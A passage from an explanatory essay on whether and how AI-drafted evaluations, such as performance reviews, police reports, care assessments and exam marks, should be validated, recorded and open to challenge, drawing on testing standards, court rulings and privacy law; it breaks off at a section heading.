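A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the AI did no better than giving everyone the average. This question had a PRMSE of 0.25. To estimate PRMSE, a tester needs some responses that at least two people rated, which is one reason many organisations don't report it.

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) suggests 0.70 as a floor for PRMSE and treats automated scores with a PRMSE above 0.95 as largely interchangeable with human ones. Between those values, ETS leaves the threshold to judgment. It says that more consequential tests need stricter limits, and that the parties should agree on them before anyone runs the analysis, so that nobody can choose a limit the system happens to meet. ETS wants thresholds to prompt people to review all the evidence, rather than to pass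 or fail a system automatically.

In one of its case studies, the test had limited consequences and many questions, which would normally allow a low threshold. ETS settled on 0.80 for a measure related to PRMSE, partly because the scoring model was so complex that nobody could tell which features of an answer produced the score. Experts could check that an older system's transparent formula rewarded the right things, which gave them evidence beyond the system's agreement with people. They had to rely more on that agreement when the model was opaque. Software that drafts evaluations with a large language model is opaque in the same way, so its vendors should expect to meet a higher standard of agreement.

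### When the average passes and both groups fail

Suppose an employer wants AI to propose ratings on a five-point scale and tries it on 200 reviews. Managers have already rated the same employees without seeing the AI's output. The AI draws on each employee's written self-assessment, and 40 of the employees write in English as a second language. The ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Employees | Number | AI average minus managers' average | Standardized mean difference | Within 0.15? |
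|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | +0.10 | +0.125 | Yes |
| Second-language writers | 40 | −0.20 | −0.25 | No |
| All others | 160 | +0.175 | +0.22 | No |

The system passes the overall check because its errors partly cancel. Of the 200 people, 160 gain 0.175 points each and 40 lose 0.20, for an average gain of 0.10. An employer that looked only at the first row would approve the system, even though it would put second-language writers 0.375 points, almost half a standard deviation, behind colleagues whom the managers had rated equally.

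If the vendor corrects for this by subtracting 0.10 from every rating, the overall difference drops to zero and the other employees come within the limit, at +0.09. But the correction widens the gap for second-language writers, whose ratings are then 0.30 points below their managers' ratings, a standardized difference of −0.375.

Testers therefore normally examine groups separately. ETS divides each group's difference by the standard deviation of the whole sample, as in the table, and reports that testers commonly set the limit for groups at 0.10 or 0.15. Kappa should also be calculated for each group. Yandi (2026), in *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring*, simulated 216 combinations of scoring faults and warns that a single overall coefficient can hide a bias against one group.

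Forty people are also too few to settle the matter. If the gaps between individual AI and manager ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for the second-language writers runs from about −0.48 to −0.02, so the bias could be severe or close to zero. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 on either side of the estimate would take more than 200 second-language writers, and most employers don't have that many. A vendor with hundreds of customers could pool their data to get a large enough sample.

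This check uses the managers' ratings as the reference, so it allows for real differences in performance between groups. Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, calls the underlying idea separation, meaning that among people who are equal on the quality being measured, the AI's output should not depend on their group. But the managers' ratings are only a proxy for that quality. If managers mark second-language writers down unfairly and the AI does the same, the table will show no difference.

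### Testing the scorer itself

Texas has a further safeguard that employers could copy. A random sample of about a tenth of responses goes to human raters who do not see the software's score, so the agency can compare two independent judgments. In spring 2024, every question met the agency's limits on this sample.

Ordinary sign-off produces nothing comparable, because the manager reads the draft first. If managers accept 95% of an AI's proposed ratings, that could be because the drafts are very good or because the managers approve them without checking. Vendors have this figure readily available, and it would be easy to mistake for validation.

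Agreement is also only part of what a tester would want to know. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, assembled a set of checks and tried them on 12,976 school essays covering eight topics. They trained DistilBERT, a language model, to predict the human scores. DistilBERT is small and old by current standards, so the results are of little use for judging today's systems, but the checks would work on any of them.

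In their first test, Debelak and Ziegler split each essay in two and had the model score the halves separately, to see whether its scores for the same writer were consistent. After a standard correction for length, the reliability estimates ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. The researchers considered this satisfactory, but noted that the two halves of an essay can differ in actual quality.

They then inserted ten random letters into each essay, which should hardly matter to a judgment of overall quality. When the model predicted exact scores, the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.98, so the ranking barely changed. But when it sorted essays into high and low, the stray letters moved almost 9% of the test essays from high to low and practically none the other way. Fifty stray letters moved more than a fifth of the essays down. The researchers wanted a drop in this case, because a system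 whose scores don't fall when a text is badly damaged can't be measuring its quality.

They had no information about the writers' sex or first language, so they compared essay topics instead. On one topic the model placed 12 percentage points more essays in the high group than the human raters did, while on several others the difference was close to zero. The version that predicted exact scores showed no such bias. A system can therefore show no bias on a continuous scale and still be biased at the cut-off, so an employer that uses ratings to decide whether someone gets a bonus should test for bias at the cut-off.

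### Validating prose

Most of what the AI wrote about the analyst was prose. Debelak and Ziegler acknowledge that their methods don't apply to verbal feedback. They suggest turning features of the text into numbers, for example with a readability formula or a language model's rating of emotional tone, and having people check the results. Measuring tone would help catch software that writes more coldly about some employees than others. But a readability formula would give "shows initiative" and "lacks initiative" the same score, and neither measure would show whether a comment is true.

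Validity theory already covers written comments. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who train and assess through simulation, applies Kane's links to a "score or written narrative". A narrative should capture the key aspects of the observed performance, a synthesis of several narratives should reflect performance across the whole area, and the conclusion should hold in real life as well as in the test. Employers lack a procedure, but they could assemble one from methods that testers already use.

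A validation study would start with a sample of employees whose managers write evaluations from their own notes before seeing any AI draft. The AI then drafts evaluations of the same people from the same notes. Reviewers who don't know whether a manager or the AI wrote each text break both texts into single claims and check each claim against the notes and the other text.

| Claim | In the notes? | AI draft | Manager's own text | Finding |
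|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four reports were late | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accurate |
| Another team caused one of the delays | Yes | No | Yes | The AI left out a fact that changes the meaning |
| Her client material is good | Yes, a client praised it | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| She should show more initiative | No, only quiet meetings and two requests | Yes | No | Unsupported characterisation |

A claim that appears only in the AI's draft may still be correct, because the manager may have forgotten something from February that the software included. The reviewers therefore check the notes before they call it an error. They should count errors in facts, ratings, characterisations and recommendations separately. Otherwise a long list of correct dates will hide a few baseless remarks about character.

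The procedure also needs to measure what a draft implies. One way is to give the AI's draft and the manager's evaluation to readers who have never met the employee and ask what rating each text implies. These ratings are numbers, so kappa and the standardized mean difference can be computed for the whole sample and for each group. If readers infer a 2 from the AI's draft and a 3 from the manager's evaluation, the draft is harsher, even if every sentence in it is correct.

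For some employees, two people who worked with them should write evaluations independently. This measures the human level of agreement that the degradation check requires. If two managers who know the analyst equally well share only half of their characterisations, it is unreasonable to expect software to match either of them nine times out of ten. Such low agreement would also suggest that the employer should be more careful with characterisations from any author.

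Debelak and Ziegler's method of altering the input is easy to apply to drafting systems. The draft should say the same things after a tester changes the employee's name, reorders the notes or adds a few typing errors to a self-assessment, but it should change if the tester deletes the client's praise. Another simple check is to run identical notes through the system several times. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, hold that operational scoring systems must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same score. Drafts need not match word for word, but a claim that an employee lacks initiative shouldn't appear in some runs and not in others.

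The managers' texts are the weakest part of this design. ETS accepts human ratings as a standard only with evidence that the raters followed the scoring rules, were unbiased as a group and received their cases effectively at random. Managers almost never meet these conditions, and nobody would want to assign employees to managers at random for the sake of a study. Agreement with managers shows only that the AI writes what they would have written. Checking whether those texts are accurate requires other evidence, such as delivery records or clients' views.

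Defenders of the signature can reasonably object that the draft doesn't need testing because it isn't what goes into the file. Lorié and Dadey argue that the threat to validity grows as people become more dependent on the AI. An expert who asks software for sample test questions, and can reject every one, depends on it very little, while a teacher who receives AI recommendations about a student, without seeing how the system reached them, depends on it a great deal. The analyst's manager is closer to the expert, and the manager's manager is closer to the teacher. A good study would therefore compare three texts: the manager's independent evaluation, the raw draft and the version that a manager signed. If the unsupported sentence about initiative is still in the signed version, the manager's review did not correct the drafting system's error.

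### Is a workplace review a test?

Many managers would reject the comparison with a test. Everyone who takes a test does the same tasks under the same conditions, so their scores can be compared. The analyst's job is different from everyone else's, and her manager has watched her do it for a year and knows things that no scoring guide would include. Employers have also long relied on managers' opinions without validating them. And a firm of fifty people would spend more on a validation study than on the reviews.

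The first point is correct, but it doesn't help the case for the software. Ratings are harder to compare when people do different work, so an employer that uses them to rank staff for redundancy needs better evidence than a testing company does. Measurement specialists would agree that most managers are poor raters. ETS expects human raters to train, pass a qualifying test and accept continuous monitoring. Employers can hardly do that with every manager, but a drafting product is one system with thousands of users, so a vendor can test it once and every customer benefits.

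Cost is the more serious difficulty, and Cizek's distinction suggests a way to divide it between vendor and employer. The vendor should supply the large study of its drafts' accuracy, broken down by group, since only the vendor has enough cases. The employer has to justify its own use of the tool, and can run a small local check with perhaps twenty reviews that managers write before they open the software. Twenty reviews are too few for a trustworthy kappa, but enough to reveal a tool that regularly invents character traits.

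ETS's principle that evidence should rise with the stakes would also save employers a good deal of work. A draft that helps a manager prepare for a conversation, and that nobody keeps, needs very little validation. In a permanent record, however, a comment that began as advice can later count towards a dismissal. An employer that keeps such comments has to validate them for the most serious use it allows, or forbid that use. Forbidding it takes far less work, but few of the employers' rules described so far do so.

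The managers' objection does succeed against one version of this view. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scores complement human ones, and the familiar limits depend on trained raters and an agreed scoring guide. The validation procedure therefore transfers to performance reviews much better than the numerical limits do. A vendor that announced a kappa of 0.71 for its reviews would be relying on a standard meant for conditions its product doesn't meet.

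### Professional standards

The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the main rulebook for American testing, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The current edition dates from 2014. Johnson notes that it discusses four views of fairness: fair treatment during testing, lack of measurement bias, access to the construct and the validity of each individual's score. All four would make sense for a performance review. For instance, the second-language writers lack access to the construct if the AI judges their work through their English.

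A technical brief from ACT (2021), which runs a large American college admissions test, lists other codes for testing companies that are relevant to automated scoring, including international guidelines on quality control and on computer-based testing. None of this guidance binds a company that sells review software unless a customer writes it into the contract.

A joint committee is revising the *Standards* and has organised sessions to present its proposed changes to AERA and NCME members and collect their comments. The proposals include changes to the chapters on scoring and on the rights and responsibilities of people who take and use tests. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that members who answered a survey wanted the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation, and to be relevant to many types of assessment.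 The second request could matter more for workplaces, since it might bring AI-drafted reviews under standards that most personnel departments have never had reason to consult. Until the revision appears, anyone who wants to hold a drafting system to the profession's standards has to use an edition published eight years before ChatGPT was released.

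## The view that the record must show its origins and be open to challenge

A drafting system that passes every test will still get some people wrong. Even if the analyst knows the error rate is 2%, she can't tell from that whether the sentence about her initiative is one of the mistakes. To find out, she has to see the sentence, learn where it came from and be able to contest it. People who hold the third view want institutions to make that possible.

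People who hold this view start from the idea that institutions exercise power through the records they make as well as the decisions they announce. Karl Hopkins made this case in August 2026 in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, after more than 17 years in British public service, including policing and safeguarding. A case summary affects what the next official treats as relevant and what anyone can later challenge. It can also turn a witness's hesitation into confident administrative language.

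Hopkins points to Horizon, the British Post Office accounting system whose false shortfalls led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers, and to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly billed welfare recipients. Neither used generative AI, but in both cases the institution trusted an account its own system had produced, and the people affected had to disprove it, often without being able to find out how the system had reached it. Hopkins therefore wants public bodies, which now tend to treat AI drafting as office software, to govern it as record-making.

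### Four safeguards

Hopkins proposes four safeguards. The institution should keep the original interview or document so that anyone can check the summary against it. It should keep the AI's draft when a record may affect someone's rights, services, care or legal status. It should log what the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected. And it should link important statements to their evidence with a timestamp or short reference, especially statements that draw conclusions about a person's behaviour.

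For the analyst's review, the employer would keep the manager's page of notes and the AI's raw paragraph. The log would show that the manager changed "polished" to "excellent", added the client's name and left the sentence about initiative alone. That sentence would link to its evidence, some quiet meetings and two requests for a written brief, so that readers could see how little supported the judgment.

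Links don't reveal omissions, though. The draft never mentioned the other team's late figures, so a reader would find them only by going back to the notes. The source therefore matters even when every sentence has a reference. The log also can't show whether the manager read a sentence that stayed unchanged.

### Corrections that nobody counts

When a reviewer fixes the software's error, the finished file usually looks as if the software had made no mistake. Hopkins argues that an organisation may therefore be unable to tell a reliable tool from a weak one that careful staff keep correcting.

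Suppose one tool makes 2 serious errors in every 100 drafts and staff miss both, while another makes 20 and staff catch 18. The tools would look equally accurate in an audit of the finished files, with two errors each. But if workloads rise and staff catch only half of the errors, the second tool would leave ten in the files and the first no more than two.

Hopkins wants organisations to log substantive corrections as near misses and measure the "correction burden", meaning how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft. This would change how councils see the social workers who saved no time because they checked every line, since their corrections are some of the best evidence a council has about its software.

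A low number of corrections is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the drafts were good or that the team only skimmed them. To find out which, an organisation would need to recheck a sample of finished records against their sources. It would also have to keep the figures out of staff appraisals, or people would have a reason to stop logging their corrections.

### A draft designed to disappear

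Axon built Draft One on the opposite principle. In 2025 EFF examined user manuals, emails, department policies and police reports, many of them obtained through public records requests. It found that officers sign an acknowledgement before copying the edited text into the department's records, and that the AI's draft is gone once they close the window.

Axon deliberately chose not to keep the first draft. At a recorded roundtable, one of its product managers explained that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. That comparison works for the officer's own revisions, but the software wrote the first draft, and a court would need that draft to separate the software's words from the officer's.

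Draft One's logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with the software. In Frederick, Colorado, the department struggled to find its AI-assisted reports until Axon, which tracks them internally, exported the data.

As EFF points out, an officer whose testimony contradicts the report can claim that the AI wrote the contradictory passage, and nobody can easily disprove it. If the AI did invent the passage, an honest officer has no draft to prove it and takes the blame. EFF campaigns against police use of these tools, but its account of the deletion of drafts comes from Axon's own staff.

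### What California requires

California's governor signed SB 524 into law on 10 October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. Its rules are now in *Penal Code section 13663*, and each has gaps.

| Subject | What the law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The report names every AI program used and states that AI wrote it fully or in part | Which parts the AI wrote |
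| Signature | The officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | Judgments that go beyond facts |
| Draft | The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report | Later drafts, if the officer runs the tool again |
| Audit trail | The agency records who used the AI and which footage the report drew on | A log of edits, or any duty to keep the footage |
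| Vendor | The company may use the data only for the agency's purposes or under a court order | A ban on access, since the vendor may still use the data to fix faults, reduce bias or refine the system |

The law also treats only the signed report, not the AI's draft, as the officer's statement. Lawyers therefore cannot present a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer once said, and police have one less reason to resist keeping drafts.

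The Federation of American Scientists describes the audit trail as a record of subsequent changes, but the code doesn't require such a record. A reader can see the net difference by comparing the first draft with the signed report, but if a supervisor also edited the report, the comparison won't show who made which change.

The law is narrower than its title suggests. It applies to software that writes narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. Some products work from facts the officer types in, and the law may not cover them.

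An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have made agencies keep and label every AI-generated draft and interim version, according to Brian Marvel, president of PORAC, a police officers' association (KVPR, 2025). PORAC objected to the administrative burden and legal liability, and legislators narrowed the text. Axon told KVPR that it would comply with the law, so the version of Draft One sold in California can no longer work as EFF described.

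Section 13663 gives no new rights to the person a police report describes. Kate Chatfield, who leads the state's public defenders' association, supported the law in a California State Senate press release, saying that police narratives too often become "the default truth". Defence lawyers can ask for the draft through ordinary court disclosure. Witnesses and people who are never charged have no court case through which to ask for it, and the law doesn't entitle them to see or dispute the report.

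Utah acted earlier but requires less. Its law took effect on 7 May 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025), and requires AI-assisted police reports to carry a disclaimer and a certification that the author has read them for accuracy. It doesn't require anyone to keep the draft. In 2026 the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish which safeguards their software offers, such as a minimum amount of human editing, and whether officers can switch them off. The state senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House sent it back and it went no further, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). CNA (2026), a research organisation, counts Texas and Colorado among the states that govern police use of AI, but the Federation of American Scientists lists only Utah and California as having laws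 specifically on AI-written reports.

### Does anyone read the label?

In November 2026 a court commissioner in Arizona read two labels and acted on them, a counterexample to the common objection that people ignore labels as they ignore cookie notices.

The first concerned a state trooper's report about a man accused of driving drunk at 100 miles per hour. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper's report ended with a notice that he or she had used Truleo, a drafting tool, and that the content reflected the trooper's own observations. The commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, could not tell whether AI had written the allegations. He declined to find probable cause and released the man. Prosecutors could still pursue the case.

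The second report, from the town of Gilbert, carried Draft One's standard acknowledgement. According to the Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge. The main reason was that, according to the report's narrative, the suspect had made no specific threats, not that AI had been used. Fenzel let the lesser charges stand but gave the report limited weight because it included so little information about what the AI had contributed.

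These rulings show the problem with labeling a report as AI-assisted without including the AI's draft. Fenzel knew that software had helped but could not find out how. The trooper's department requires officers to check each draft against the camera footage and has a supervisor review it, but the report showed none of that work.

County prosecutors have offered police a longer label in a template sent on 10 November. It states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that all factual information came from the officer's investigation. An officer who used AI to fix grammar could sign that truthfully, but it describes Draft One poorly, because Draft One writes the narrative from the camera's audio. If every officer pastes in the same paragraph, a judge will learn no more from it than Fenzel learned from the shorter notices.

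Labels are more useful to auditors than to individual readers, and they help auditors even if no one else reads them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure on every Draft One report, and with a keyword search for it the office found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months. An auditor could compare a sample of these with the footage.

### What the person described can do

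Keeping a draft helps the analyst only if she can access it. Laws on personal records give people up to four remedies: they can see the file, correct its facts, dispute its opinions and add their own statement. These remedies are much weaker for opinions than for facts, although most of an evaluation is opinion.

| Law | Seeing an opinion | Changing an opinion | Adding a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
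| US student records (FERPA) | Yes, within 45 days of asking | No | After an unsuccessful hearing, which schools need not hold over an opinion |
| EU data protection (GDPR) | Yes, normally within a month | Only if the record misstates what the assessor thought | Yes, if the data are incomplete |
| UK data protection | Yes, with exceptions such as confidential references | Rarely, since the statute ties inaccuracy to matters of fact | Yes, if the data are incomplete |
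| Massachusetts personnel records | Yes, within five business days of asking | By agreement, or by legal action over information the employer should have known was false | Yes, over any disagreement |

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers American schools and colleges that receive federal education money. Parents can ask a school to amend a record they consider inaccurate or misleading, and can demand a hearing if it refuses. If they lose, they may add a statement, which the school must keep with the disputed passage and include whenever it discloses that passage. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college.

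But the US Department of Education reads the law as letting families challenge facts that a school recorded wrongly, not grades, opinions or substantive decisions about a student. A parent could have a wrong test date corrected but not the comment "shows little curiosity", whether a person or an AI wrote it. The law also exempts notes that teachers keep to themselves as a memory aid, so a family may be able to read the comment but not the evidence behind it.

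The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a better argument, based on a court case about an exam. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the GDPR's predecessor, that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data because they express an opinion about the candidate's work. Candidates can't use the right of correction to improve their answers afterwards, but the court said a comment could be inaccurate if it failed to record the examiner's actual evaluation.

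That example could matter a great deal for AI drafts. Suppose the analyst works in Dublin, and her manager had no view of her initiative but approved the sentence about it without reading it. The record then attributes to the manager an opinion the manager never held. The analyst could call that inaccurate without having to prove that she has initiative. British guidance supports a similar conclusion. The UK's regulator regards a recorded opinion as hard to challenge for inaccuracy as long as the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is.

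The manager has an obvious answer, which is to have read the sentence and agreed with it. Signing a text is a normal way of adopting it. To contest that, the analyst would need the draft and some record of what the manager did with it, such as a log showing that the manager opened the review for nine seconds. If the employer holds such material, she can normally ask for it as her own personal data. If the software deleted it, she has a right to information that no longer exists. (European law separately restricts some decisions made without meaningful human involvement.)

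A related rule in both an EU directive on law enforcement data and the UK's Data Protection Act requires police, as far as possible, to distinguish data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. California's label does not make this distinction, and a fluent AI narrative tends to obscure it.

Massachusetts has one of the more useful personnel-file laws. An employer must tell employees within ten days of adding information that could count against them for promotion, pay or discipline, whereas under the other laws the person mostly has to suspect a problem and ask. An employee who disagrees with an entry can attach a written statement, and the employer must include it whenever it sends the entry to anyone else. The statute doesn't limit these statements to errors of fact, so the analyst could write that she asked for briefs to avoid mistakes.

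An employee's statement attached to a review leaves the original judgment in place, and a later reader may still believe the manager. But the statement at least puts a second account beside the first. If next year's drafting software reads past reviews, the employer should make sure it also reads the attached statements. Otherwise, the new review may repeat the criticism without the reply.

### What carers wanted

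The experiment with carers that Jed Meers presented to social work staff gives some idea of how people described in records see this. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), Meers, Leishman and colleagues recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed answers from 1,102. Each carer read one of three versions of a story about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long needs assessment at home, then rated the process on nine aspects of fairness. Five of the average ratings follow, on a scale whose midpoint is 3.

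| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |

The checked AI summary and the typed notes did not differ significantly on six of the nine aspects, including transparency and information, where the AI summary scored only slightly higher.

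Control had the lowest average of all nine aspects in every version, including the one with no AI. None of the versions let Alex see the record before the social worker used it. Some carers raised this in their written comments. One asked whether the person would get a copy of the summary and be able to correct it, and said this "should be done automatically". Another wanted both the claimant and the assessor to be able to reject the text.

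These comments support the third view, but the experiment didn't test it. No group read a version in which Alex received the summary, so we don't know how much that would have raised the ratings. The carers came from an online panel that doesn't represent the country, and they were judging a story. About half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment, but only a tenth had been through one themselves.

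### The cost of keeping everything

Drafts are cheap to store because a report is a few kilobytes of plain text. A police force could keep a hundred thousand first drafts in less than a gigabyte. Recordings take far more space, and staff have to find, redact and disclose them when someone asks for them.

Privacy is a more serious problem. If a council keeps every draft, it also keeps the invented suicidal thoughts that the social worker deleted. A careless search could bring them up again, and under European data protection law, organisations must not hold more personal data than they need or keep it for longer than they need it. Hopkins limits draft retention to records that may affect someone's rights, care or legal status, which would exclude most routine letters. Institutions can store the drafts they do keep separately from the file and open them only for an audit or a dispute.

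Keeping recordings is harder to justify. The carers rated privacy much lower when software recorded the conversation, even with a human check, and the scenario they rated didn't mention keeping the audio for years. But some tools allow recordings to be kept for only 30 days, which is too short if a parent doesn't see the assessment until later.

An institution could borrow from Massachusetts and shorten the wait by sending people the record promptly, giving them perhaps three months to dispute it, and deleting the recording afterwards unless they had objected. That would work for the analyst and for most adults who receive care, but not for a young child in care, who may first read the file as an adult and have nobody to ask about it but the institution that wrote it. For those files, the institution would have to keep the recording about as long as the record.

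Such rules also cover only the software an institution supplies. If a teacher copies report comments from a personal chatbot account, the school has no draft to keep, so it must either provide a tool that saves drafts or require teachers to hand theirs over.

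## The view that some judgments must be written by a person

Even if a complete set of drafts and logs showed that software came up with the sentence about the analyst's initiative, the sentence still wouldn't describe something her manager had noticed. People who hold the fourth view think this defect is serious enough that a person should write some judgments from the start. They argue that an evaluation is a kind of testimony, that reading a draft changes what the signer remembers and thinks, and that people have a claim to be judged by someone who can give reasons. These arguments support different rules and are weaker against software that only tidies up wording.

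### An evaluation as testimony

A later reader of the file can't check whether the analyst lacks initiative, so they have to rely on the manager's judgment. That judgment is useful because the manager watched her work for a year, and the reader assumes the sentence is based on that. If an AI drafted the sentence and the manager left it in, the reader learns only that the manager saw nothing wrong with it. Most people would accept many remarks about a colleague that they would never have thought to make.

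The law professor Andrew Ferguson raises this problem for police reports in a 2025 law review article, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Mary Fan, reviewing a draft of the article for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, finds a compelling case that it matters who is named as a report's author and who does the work of writing it, and that officers lose some responsibility for a report when software writes the first draft. Axon's Draft One writes in the first person, as Stanley (2024) points out in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. A draft can therefore include the words "I observed" before the officer has told anyone what he or she observed.

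Officers can put more of their own observations into the draft by speaking during the encounter. According to Resch's *Generative Suspicion*, a guide for defence lawyers, Axon tells officers in its own guide to "narrate out loud" and "echo back" what suspects say. An officer who says "I can smell alcohol" has at least supplied that sentence. But the officer is then composing part of the report in front of the suspect, while thinking about what the software needs.

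Ferguson also thinks that writing disciplines the writer. Officers who must write down their reasons for a stop or a search remind themselves of the legal limits, and a supervisor who reads those reasons can tell which officers don't know the limits. If software supplies the reasons in good legal form, the supervisor learns less about the officer. Ferguson adds that the tedium of paperwork discourages needless arrests. That point is weaker, because tedium can also discourage an officer from recording a victim's complaint.

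One objection is that much of this writing was never personal. Fan notes that lawyers have long read reports in which officers changed little except the date, the names and a few details, and Ferguson accepts that many reports are mostly forms with drop-down menus. Such boilerplate is poor testimony, but experienced readers recognise and discount it. An AI draft that mentions the analyst's planning meetings and her two requests for a brief, however, reads as if it were written by someone who was paying attention.

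Another answer is to label the draft, so that nobody mistakes it for the signer's own account. Readers then know to trust the sentence less, but they still don't have the observation they wanted. A lawyer could try to get that observation from the officer in court. Resch lists questions Ferguson suggests for this, such as how long the officer spent comparing the draft with the recording. An officer who can answer them well has made the report his or her own in most ways that matter. However, nobody cross-examines a manager about an annual review, and Ferguson points out in an article republished by FlaglerLive that so few cases go to trial that there may never be a chance to question the officer either.

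The testimony argument applies to characterisations and to perceptions that no device recorded, such as whether a suspect seemed frightened, but not to facts that a reader can check, such as the two late reports.

### What reading a draft does to the signer

The ACLU's case against AI-drafted police reports relies heavily on concerns about officers' memory. The organisation wants officers to give their account of an incident before they see any video, because later information can change what a person remembers. On that reasoning, an officer's memory is separate evidence from the footage. Stanley argues that if software writes the report from the camera's audio, the court gets only the recording and a summary of it, and the summary may also change what the officer remembers. The microphone may also have picked up something the officer never heard, and the draft could then be used to justify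 a search that had no grounds at the time.

Police forces already disagree about whether officers should watch body-camera footage before giving their own account. *Law and (rec)order*, a study of body-worn cameras and memory, reports that a minority of forces forbid officers to watch it until they have written a report or answered questions, especially after shootings. Watching first may make an account more accurate, but it makes it harder to find out what the officer perceived at the time. That perception may be the most important thing for a court to know when it must decide whether the officer had reason to feel threatened.

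Experiments show that AI can alter memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), participants watched a silent two-and-a-half-minute film of an armed robbery, and some then answered questions from an AI "police chatbot", which increased their false memories. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) reports similar effects from AI-edited images and videos, and warns that people with little memory of an event may become more confident as their recall gets worse. A manager trying in December to remember an employee's work in February is in much the same position. But these experiments used questions, images and videos designed to mislead, whereas most of a decent draft is true. They make it plausible that an AI draft could distort a manager's memory, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

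A draft can also affect judgment when memory doesn't matter. A teacher can reread an essay while marking it, but a suggested mark still gives the teacher a starting point. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) quotes a warning from a working paper by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, that checking AI marks can let people "omit the thinking required by the original task". The working paper notes that this anchoring doesn't arise when people and software mark in parallel. In one randomised experiment, Greek teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly low mark when they believed AI had given it.

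According to Ofqual's paper, there is no gain in efficiency if a person properly reviews every response. Jim Dickinson concludes in his Wonkhe article that a first pass by AI saves time only when the academic doesn't redo the thinking. This is less true of written evaluations, because a manager who has already decided what to say about the analyst can still save time by having AI do the writing.

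Unaided memory can also be wrong. *A comparison of recall methods for high-stress critical incidents in police training* acknowledges that officers' accounts can be inaccurate and lead to wrongful convictions. But an independent account is useful even if it is no better than the recording, because a disagreement between the two alerts someone to investigate. A report written from the recording will seldom disagree with it.

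Stanley suggests that officers could record a spoken account, which software would transcribe and lightly clean up, while the department keeps the audio. So the ACLU can accept software that produces an editable first draft, as long as the officer gives a spoken account first.

### A claim to be judged by someone

Even an accurate judgment may seem disrespectful if nobody thought about the person it describes. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes qualifications as a social contract. Students work for years on the understanding that trained examiners will judge the results, and that students can challenge a mark and have someone review it. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, thinks students should be able to ask why they got their mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also warned that appeals would be "complex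 and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

The law on university complaints gives this view some support. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints, can't consider matters of academic judgment. The Office defines these as matters on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. Dickinson argues that this exemption therefore applies only if an expert has looked at the work and formed a view, so a student can still dispute whether anyone did.

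An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than a detection tool's result. Dickinson notes that markers will give a different account once AI is officially part of the process.

The rule is in effect a bargain: outsiders won't second-guess the university's discretion, and in return the student gets a qualified person's actual judgment. The weak rights to have opinions corrected in school and personnel files make most sense as a similar bargain. The analyst has to put up with her manager's opinion of her because the manager actually holds it. If nobody holds the opinion, there is much less reason to keep her from correcting it.

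Ofqual objects that large language models are "black boxes", and critics can reply that people aren't very good at giving reasons either. An examiner can't always explain why an essay got 14 rather than 15, and may invent a reason afterwards. Accuracy also matters to the person judged, and it's hard to argue that a wrong grade from a tired examiner shows a student more respect than a correct one from software.

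If the person judged has a claim to a human judgment, that person should be able to waive it. An employee who distrusts her manager might prefer an AI draft based on the project records. The respect argument therefore supports a right to ask for a human judgment better than it supports a general ban on AI-written ones. The argument also has little to do with who typed the words, because a manager who thinks about the analyst for an hour and lets software phrase the result has treated her better than one who types "lacks initiative" in ten seconds.

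### Institutions that have refused

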